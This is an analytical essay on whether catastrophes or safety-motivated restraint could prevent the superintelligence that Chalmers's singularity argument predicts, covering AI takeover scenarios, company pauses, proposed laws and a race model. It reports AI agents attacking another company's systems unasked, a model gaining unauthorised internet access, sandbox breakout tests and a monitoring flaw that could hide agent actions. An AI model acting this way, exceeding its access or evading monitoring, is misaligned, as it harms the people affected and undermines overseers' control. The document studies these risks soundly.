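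Pandemic risk also accumulates over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) presents a simple model of how long a civilisation lasts when many people have the means to end it. In one example, a million such people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is about one in a thousand a year, and half of all civilisations would stop communicating within about 700 years. If AI made the necessary skills available to ten million people with the same inclinations, the risk would rise to one in a hundred a year and that time would fall to about 70 years, which is short enough to matter for an argument about the coming centuries. These results depend on the assumed inputs, and the model leaves open whether survivors could rebuild.

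Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual loss of control, in which people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take those decisions back. This scenario fails the target test completely, since the chip plants keep running and AI companies or their automated successors go on improving their products. It may even make AI++ more likely, because people who have lost control of AI development can no longer stop it.

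A successful takeover by an AI+ would usually not be a defeater either. The system would want to keep the power stations and computers it had taken over, and Cotra thinks AI systems might hold stable control of the world while still relying on people for some physical work. Whether AI++ followed would depend largely on whether the AI systems in control wanted successors. An unsuccessful or prolonged takeover is more likely to be a defeater. If people bombed data centres and chip plants to win, or the two sides fought until neither had a functioning industry, the effects could resemble those of a nuclear war.

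So war and pandemic are the more plausible AI-caused defeaters. Loss of control and takeover feature more in arguments about superintelligence, but they mostly leave the path to superintelligence open. To show that either war or pandemic is a defeater, one must still argue that recovery would fail.

### The singularity bomb

In a footnote about competitive pressures on AI design, Chalmers describes a case in which the pursuit of catastrophe could also drive an intelligence explosion. A "singularity bomb" is an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet or a certain population. Its secondary goal is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same goals, until one of them succeeds.

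In this case, the intelligence explosion is a means of causing the catastrophe, so whether AI++ arrives depends on how difficult the destruction is. If the target is a small population, the first AI+ may be able to kill it without help. It would then have no reason to build a successor, and its own line of machines would end before AI++, though other builders, human or artificial, could continue. If the target is the whole planet, the first few generations may be unable to destroy it. They would keep designing better systems, and AI++ might well exist before one of them succeeded.

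The usual relation between severity and prevention is therefore reversed. One would expect an attempt to destroy the planet to be a surer defeater than an attempt to destroy one population. But the more ambitious goal requires more intelligence, so it gives the machines more reason to reach AI++ first. They would also have reason to protect their chips and power supply until the last moment, which an accidental disaster would not do. (All of this assumes that each system can give its successor the same goals, which may be difficult.)

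### Prinz's argument that a singularity leads to doom

Jesse Prinz found a very different route from a singularity to a catastrophe. Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, claims that Chalmers's reasoning proves both too much and too little. If it were right, he says, it would follow that the singularity already exists, and in that case we are doomed. Chalmers sets out the argument in his reply, and it runs roughly as follows:

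1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings now run simulations of people like us.
2. Simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated.
3. Our creators would not want us to reach AI++, because we might then threaten them.
4. They will therefore probably destroy us before we get there.

The second step comes from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Part of its appeal is that such simulations might take relatively little computing power. As Bostrom explains in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, they wouldn't have to reproduce the universe down to the quantum level, only in enough detail to keep simulated people from noticing anything odd.

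The destruction that Prinz predicts would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, but an unusual one, because the creators' superintelligence would prevent us from building our own. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, summarises Prinz's position as a dilemma. Either we are already uploads (minds that run on computers) and the singularity is here, or we are not and it will not happen. We are doomed in both cases, though Prinz adds that we have nothing to worry about.

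Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but rejects the third step. He expects most simulations to run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might start millions of simulated universes at once, leave them running overnight and then collect statistics. The main danger to the creators comes from observing a simulation, since its inhabitants could then influence them. The creators could probably find ways to contain unobserved simulations. They would therefore have little reason to interfere with us.

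This is speculation about how superintelligent scientists would behave, but so is the step it is meant to rebut. An automatic cut-off could also end a simulation that nobody was observing, but creators who trusted their containment would have less need for that safeguard. Creators studying how civilisations develop also might not want to stop every simulation just before its most important event.

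Someone who is very worried about early AI catastrophes, such as AI-caused wars and pandemics, should also be less worried about the one Prinz predicts. His argument needs many superintelligent civilisations, or at least a few that run enormous numbers of simulations. If earlier catastrophes usually destroy civilisations before they reach AI++, there are fewer creators of simulations and less reason to think that we are simulated.

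### AI and the silence of the universe

Garrett's paper is mainly about why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. One proposed explanation is a "Great Filter", a barrier that nearly always stops life from becoming a long-lasting, detectable civilisation. Garrett suggests the barrier is AI. On his account, civilisations develop superintelligence within decades, long before they can settle other planets, so a single disaster can destroy them. He estimates that they typically last only 100 to 200 years as communicating civilisations.

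He supports this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilisations in the Galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R\* is the rate of star formation, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets per system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and advanced technology arise. L is how long a civilisation communicates. Garrett puts the product of the first three terms at about 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the next three at about 0.1, which gives N ≈ 0.01 × L. If L is between 100 and 200 years, there would be only one or two communicating civilisations in the Galaxy at any time, and astronomers would be unlikely to hear from another.

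The calculation shows that short lifetimes are compatible with silence, but long lifetimes are too if life and intelligence are rare enough. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest much smaller numbers for the terms that concern life and intelligence. If the product of these terms were a million times smaller than he assumes, civilisations could communicate for ten million years each and the Galaxy would still contain only 0.1 of them on average, so an AI catastrophe would not be needed to explain the silence.

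Garrett also combines two kinds of catastrophe that have opposite implications. In one, AI helps start a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines before anyone builds superintelligence. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. The second would explain why biological civilisations disappear, but it leaves a superintelligence behind. Garrett says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space and might spread throughout the Galaxy. If AI usually replaced its makers, we would expect to see those AIs.

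Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which is small for a civilisation with industry in space. It could cross 100 light-years in about 10,000 years and the disc of the Galaxy in about ten million, around a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. If each probe built a few more from local materials, they could spread without an enormous programme of launches. Ivliev concludes that old, stable civilisations with self-extending AI industry probably never existed in the part of the Galaxy from which they could have reached us.

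Ivliev discusses two proposals that would weaken this argument. Sergey Popov suggests that rational AI systems might see no point in expanding across the Galaxy, and John Smart suggests that advanced civilisations turn inwards towards dense, efficient computation. Ivliev replies that even a civilisation with no interest in conquest would find it worthwhile to send out a few probes as a precaution and for science. But he also predicts that the expansion would be quiet, with small machines rather than structures around stars, and astronomers could easily miss a 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt. The absence of vast engineering projects is therefore good evidence against conspicuous expansion but much weaker evidence against the kind Ivliev expects.

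If AI explains the astronomical silence, it probably does so through disasters that also destroy the AI systems, or at least stop them from expanding. Disasters before AI++ would be defeaters of the sort Chalmers describes. But a superintelligence might also arise and then destroy itself, in which case the singularity would have happened and left nothing for us to observe. We can't distinguish between these cases from the silence.

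The Great Filter also has to be far more reliable than a defeater on Earth. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technological filter: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must discover the technology, and the discovery must almost always lead to existential disaster. Even a 90 per cent chance of disaster would let one civilisation in ten through, and a single expanding civilisation might fill the Galaxy. Someone can therefore reject Garrett's explanation of the silence and still think it quite likely that an AI-caused catastrophe will prevent superintelligence on Earth.

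## How belief in the risk turns into restraint

Unlike a catastrophe, safety-motivated restraint can stop AI development only if people decide on it. During 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work over safety for days or weeks at a time. Neither company meant these pauses to prevent superintelligence, and a bill in the US Congress that would ban it was still in committee in November. Belief in the danger has so far produced very little restraint that could act as a defeater in Chalmers's sense, even though the heads of leading AI companies share that belief.

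### The steps from belief to a slower pace

Belief in the danger slows AI only if five things happen. Someone must accept that the danger is real, gain the power to act on it, and impose a limit. Someone must then enforce the limit, and the limit must slow the growth of capability instead of just moving the work elsewhere.

Suppose each of the five steps has a probability of 0.725, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability of completing all five is then 0.725⁵, or about 0.20, the figure for restraint in the earlier example. If everyone accepted the risk conclusion, the first step would be certain, but the total would rise only to about 0.28. The example also supposed that evidence of doubled danger might raise restraint to 0.50, which would require a probability of about 0.87 at every step. To have that effect, the evidence would have to do more than persuade people, such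 as bring believers to power or make them willing to pay for enforcement.

Accepting the risk conclusion doesn't commit anyone to a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was working on AI's risks by 2016, yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone can also accept the danger and conclude that careful people should build the technology before careless ones do.

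People who believe in the risk often lack the power to restrain AI development. Anyone can sign an open letter, but only a company can stop its own training runs and only a government can stop everyone's. Governments are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If a law takes three years to pass and AI capability changes greatly every few months, the law may apply to systems that are already obsolete.

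A company whose leaders believe in the danger may still decide that the drawbacks of a limit are too great. If it does impose one, outsiders need a way to check that it complies. Even full compliance may achieve little if rivals carry on or the company's own researchers later make up the lost time.

### Limits on release, training, research and superintelligence

A company that withholds a finished model from the public still has the model. This matters for the singularity argument because the amplification premise is about AI systems building better AI systems, which they can do inside a company that sells nothing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems. Withholding a model from customers would not by itself interrupt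 that work.

A limit on one training run delays the system being trained. The company's other projects continue, and so do its competitors'. Once the run resumes, AI++ is as achievable as it was before.

A limit on a class of research applies regardless of who does the work or which model they use. An example is a rule against letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. This rule targets Good's loop directly, and if it held everywhere, it could prevent the process that the amplification premise describes from starting. A limit on superintelligence itself is even more direct, since it forbids building what the argument predicts. Only these last two kinds of limit are aimed at the path to AI++, though a long enough series of halted training runs would also block it.

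### Letters and pledges before the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Thousands of people signed it, including well-known AI researchers, but no such pause followed.

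The institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. This was much more than the letter had asked for, and the prohibition would be permanent if scientists never reached that agreement.

Anthropic did have power over its own work, and it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still believed in the danger but had decided that stopping alone was not worth what it would give up, which is a failure at the third step.

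Four months later the company asked for help with this problem, writing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. Wanting that option is a weaker position than wanting to slow down now, though Semafor's *anthropic calls for ai development slowdown to ensure safety* reported it as a call for a slowdown. The company suggested a global coordination mechanism, with arms control as a model, but Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. The same month, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

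### The pauses that followed the July incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident changed what companies did more than three years of letters had.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model receives rewards for success. The company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had incidents of its own, less severe ones, and disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (An environment here is a simulated setting in which a model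 practises tasks.)

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, after a research model gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet, the company stopped all training of its most capable models and paused evaluations and much of its internal use of them. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

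During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed before it restarted training with internet access barred. This was a sensible use of the time. The pause lasted only eleven days because OpenAI was repairing a security failure, a task engineers can finish. If the company had waited for proof that its models shared human goals, the pause might not have ended yet.

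Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is a potentially expensive limit on release, but OpenAI kept the model and whatever it had learned from building it.

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons why he changed his mind about slowing down. The first is the Hugging Face incident, because he worries that more capable agents with similar goals could have caused catastrophic damage. The second is that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His goal is now "pacing the frontier", a phrase the essay links to an open letter of that name. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's,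 that companies and democratic governments agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

"Pacing" means slowing development, not halting it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks this would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. Chalmers's conclusion has a loose enough timeline to easily allow for a delay of that length.

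On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had led to the decision.

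Unlike the earlier pauses, which followed things that had gone wrong, the November delay was a precaution. It also set Anthropic back somewhat against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only eleven days, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. There may have been other reasons for the rise, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting.

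| Date in 2026 | Company | Limit | Prompt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning of its latest models | July incident | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Safety and security concerns | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and much internal use of its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
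| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | No new date reported |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | General precaution | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of a much more capable new model to develop later ones | General precaution | 14 days for each such model |

Only the last entry limits a class of research, and it is voluntary and short. None of the entries limits superintelligence itself.

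### Whether the pauses slowed anything

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is about 16 points a year, slightly more than the 14 that Epoch estimates for the period since September 2024. So neither the public appeals nor the companies' safety policies had produced a visible slowdown by September 2026.

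The index is much less informative about the pauses themselves, because GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, before OpenAI's broad pause and Anthropic's delay. Even a later edition might not show their effect. At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for 11 days would hold the score back by about 0.4 points, and Epoch's published scores for an older model, OpenAI's o1, differ by that much between two editions of the index. A complete stop of six weeks would hold it back by about 1.6 points. A pause would probably have to last several months to show clearly in the trend.

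METR, which measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff shortly before the November delay. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks at that pace would produce as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old one. In practice, some progress would continue during the delay, because researchers could still improve existing models while pretraining was delayed.

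Another of Anthropic's measures might slow it more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Some of them had led work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Reassigned researchers stop contributing to capabilities until they return, and nobody has to set a return date. But Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could move the researchers back.

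### Slowing the loop by law

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, since one company that ignored them could endanger the public. His November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a rule for pacing capability in general. The last two are the most relevant to the singularity argument.

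Under the speed limit, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. This would add a wait to every cycle of Good's loop. If it took ten generations to get from AI+ to AI++, 90-day waits would add 900 days, or about two and a half years. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add less than five months over the same ten generations. If the step from AI+ to AI++ would otherwise take only days, as some people expect, the speed limit would make an enormous practical difference. But the amplification premise allows decades for that step, so the premise would still be true.

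The pacing rule in Amodei's framework could become an indefinite ban on more capable AI. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved enough to match. The rule would cause no delay if safety research succeeded on time, but it would keep AI development below a threshold indefinitely if researchers never found a way to make systems above it safe. In that case, the rule would be a defeater. Amodei does not expect this to happen, and he calls stopping AI "infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

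Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Its leaders argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

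Chalmers also defines AI++ relative to people, so a strict cap on the gap between AI and humans would rule it out no matter how much computing power became available. But OpenAI's cap could rise as safeguards improved or as people became more capable. It is closer to a series of checkpoints than to a ban, and the first would test whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

To decide when a model has reached a checkpoint, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N pieces is

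perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict better have tended to be more capable in general.

The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for law. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce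 the limits and what role governments would play.

Outside evaluators are supposed to help with verification, but they have difficulties too. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them.

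He presses Amodei on the claim that a pause is infeasible. The worry that authoritarian states would build AI first appears to concern a pause by American companies alone. It doesn't explain what would be wrong with a pause that covered everyone. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. That is a fair request. Someone who rejects a pause only because rivals would continue should welcome an enforceable agreement, and someone who rejects it because of AI's benefits may not. (Whether rivals could keep such an agreement for decades is a separate matter.)

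### What governments have done

The US government has mostly declined to impose limits. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make companies more careful about how they build superintelligence, but it has no provision against building it.

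A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. Amodei welcomes the channel in his second essay. It may be useful if the two governments ever want to agree on limits, but so far neither has accepted any limit on training or research through it.

A much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes a temporary pause combined with a lasting ban. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system whose training uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The pause would last until a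 new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly twice that amount, so the threshold would cover many systems already in use.

The bill's ban would take effect earlier in Chalmers's sequence than its title suggests. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, which is closer to AI+ than to AI++. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reports that it would also cover systems with certain warning signs, including recursive self-improvement, evading shutdown and unauthorised cyberattacks. On a strict reading, the agents in the July incident might already be covered. Such a ban would try to stop the sequence while humans still do the design work, so that only humans need to be restrained.

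Under the bill, individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to operate. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements on safety standards. It is a serious attempt at the enforcement step, at least within the United States.

A computing limit has one clear advantage over the limits that Amodei and OpenAI propose. Developers can estimate how much computing they will use before training starts, whereas a capability test can't be completed until the model exists. However, as algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous systems. The bill's sponsors would therefore have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to computing caps, but he proposes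 no specific values.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda on its first day. That improves the bill's chances, though perhaps not by much. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January. The party has not adopted Ansari's demand. The president could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Standard notes that one of Trump's executive orders already rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

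### Public support for limits

Voters have already restrained AI by restricting data centres, mainly because they were concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 45 local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in the November elections and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. If enough places refuse data centres, AI development could slow down, and the effect on the forecast for AI++ would be the same as if people had acted out of fear. But this would not be safety-motivated restraint, and a developer could end much of the opposition by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere more remote.

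When pollsters ask about superintelligence directly, many people favour restraint. In a survey of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its 2025 statement, about 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, and respondents did not have to give anything up to support it. They might answer differently if the question mentioned slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI.

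Experiments can more easily test whether warnings change people's minds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they saw.

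The experiments support the first step from belief to restraint, since even a headline can raise concern about catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that warnings raise support for limits, because people can become more worried about AI and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they think it unenforceable or want the government to build safe AI faster. The effect of reading a headline may also fade long before an election. If voters worry most about immediate harms, politicians can satisfy many of them with rules on jobs, privacy or electricity prices that still allow superintelligence to be developed.

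## Whether restraint prevents superintelligence or delays it

Restraint would have to last for centuries to stop superintelligence from arriving within the period Chalmers's argument allows. Competition between states and the falling cost of building AI make most bans more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it. A ban could still last if it covered every country able to build superintelligence, restricted research as well as hardware, and became harder to break over time.

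### How long a ban would have to last

Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries, so a ten-year worldwide pause would not affect it, let alone pauses of a few weeks like those of 2026.

A ban meant to be permanent lasts only until someone repeals or evades it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 200 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.1 per cent, its chance of lasting that long is about 82 per cent. Whether a ban counts as preventing superintelligence or only delaying it therefore depends on a difference in yearly risk that nobody could measure in advance.

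The number of countries matters as much as the reliability of each. If ten countries could build AI++, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of abandoning the ban in any year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent a year, the rate behind the 13 per cent figure.

These calculations assume that the risk of collapse stays the same every year. The risk might rise, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve until a small group can do what once took a large company. Or it might fall, because inspectors gain experience, industries that wanted the technology disappear and people get used to living without it. The table gives the chance that a ban survives in four invented cases.

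| Yearly risk of collapse | 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent throughout | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1 per cent throughout | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.1 per cent at first, rising by 0.01 percentage points a year | 99% | 84% | 11% |
| 1 per cent at first, halving every 20 years | 92% | 78% | 75% |

The ban with a rising risk of failure looks excellent for the first decade but is the worst of the four after two centuries. The ban with a falling risk is most likely to fail early on, but if it survives its first 50 years it will probably last indefinitely. Any ban with a constant risk, however small, eventually fails, so permanent prevention requires a risk that keeps falling towards zero.

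In the earlier example, restraint had a probability of 0.20 and was assumed never to give way, and the forecast for AI++ was 0.52. The forecast is higher if restraint is instead a ban with a constant yearly risk of collapse. Assuming that a collapse within 200 years leaves enough time to build AI++, and that the probability of building it is then the usual 0.8, the forecast is 0.66 if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and 0.55 if it is 0.1 per cent.

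### Competition between states

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to popularise the word "singularity" with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which argued that no ban could prevent it. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

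This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but a weaker one against a worldwide ban, because it's unclear who the "someone else" would be. It also assumes that the winner gains something, which Vinge gives reasons to doubt. He denies that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool, and he thinks people could not confine one, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. A government that believed this would see no advantage in building such a machine, but it would still see one in each earlier step, and it might not know which step was the last safe one.

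Vinge also describes routes to superhuman intelligence that a ban on AI would not cover. People might become much more intelligent through closer links with computers, through networks or through biology, and he thought that developers were doing much of this work without recognising it as a route to superhuman intelligence. Enhanced people would not be AI++, but they would be better at designing it, and perhaps also at hiding such a project or detecting one.

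Good came to share Vinge's pessimism. The film-maker James Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when he received a computing award. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good recalled his 1965 claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. He did not develop the point about competition further.

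Cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point gave a more specific version of the same reason. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. In Chalmers's reconstruction of their reasoning, AI+ would be risky for the government, but a Chinese AI+ would be far riskier. That ranking makes sense if the main danger is what the owner would do with the system. The owner's nationality hardly matters, though, if the main danger is that nobody could control the system, and a government then has much less reason to build it first.

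Governments kept building more powerful nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which seems to support the pessimists. They later showed more restraint. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, and only nine states have any. But these governments were limiting a weapon that already existed. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent the first AI++, because one is enough to make the prediction come true.

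### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture": if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A ban that stopped superintelligence while the rest of science carried on would be a counterexample. Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

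He takes the conjecture seriously because neglected technologies get easier to develop. General progress in instruments and understanding may open an indirect route, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The yearly risk that a ban collapses therefore rises over time. For instance, a government might ban large training runs while neuroscientists learned enough about the brain to make a small one sufficient.

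However, Bostrom is discussing technologies that people fail to prioritise rather than ones they forbid. General progress also helps enforcement, because better sensors and automated analysis would make a secret project easier to find. The same advances could therefore raise or lower the risk of collapse.

The conjecture also has no deadline. If humanity banned superintelligence for 5,000 years and then built it, that would not contradict Bostrom's conjecture, but AI++ would have arrived long after Chalmers's "within centuries". Someone can therefore accept that every possible technology eventually arrives and still think that a ban could defeat the singularity argument. The conjecture is also compatible with research as a whole stopping, though a government would deliberately stop all research only if it were very frightened of AI.

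### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

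Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worth about s − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

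s = Δ/e

or full safety if its lead is greater than e. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With full enmity, it is 80 per cent.

More teams raise the chance of disaster because the best two are usually closer together. With μ = 1 and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. If skill counts for more than risk-taking (a higher μ), leads are longer, so the leader can take more precautions and still win. With two teams and μ = 4, the average chance of disaster falls to about 23 per cent.

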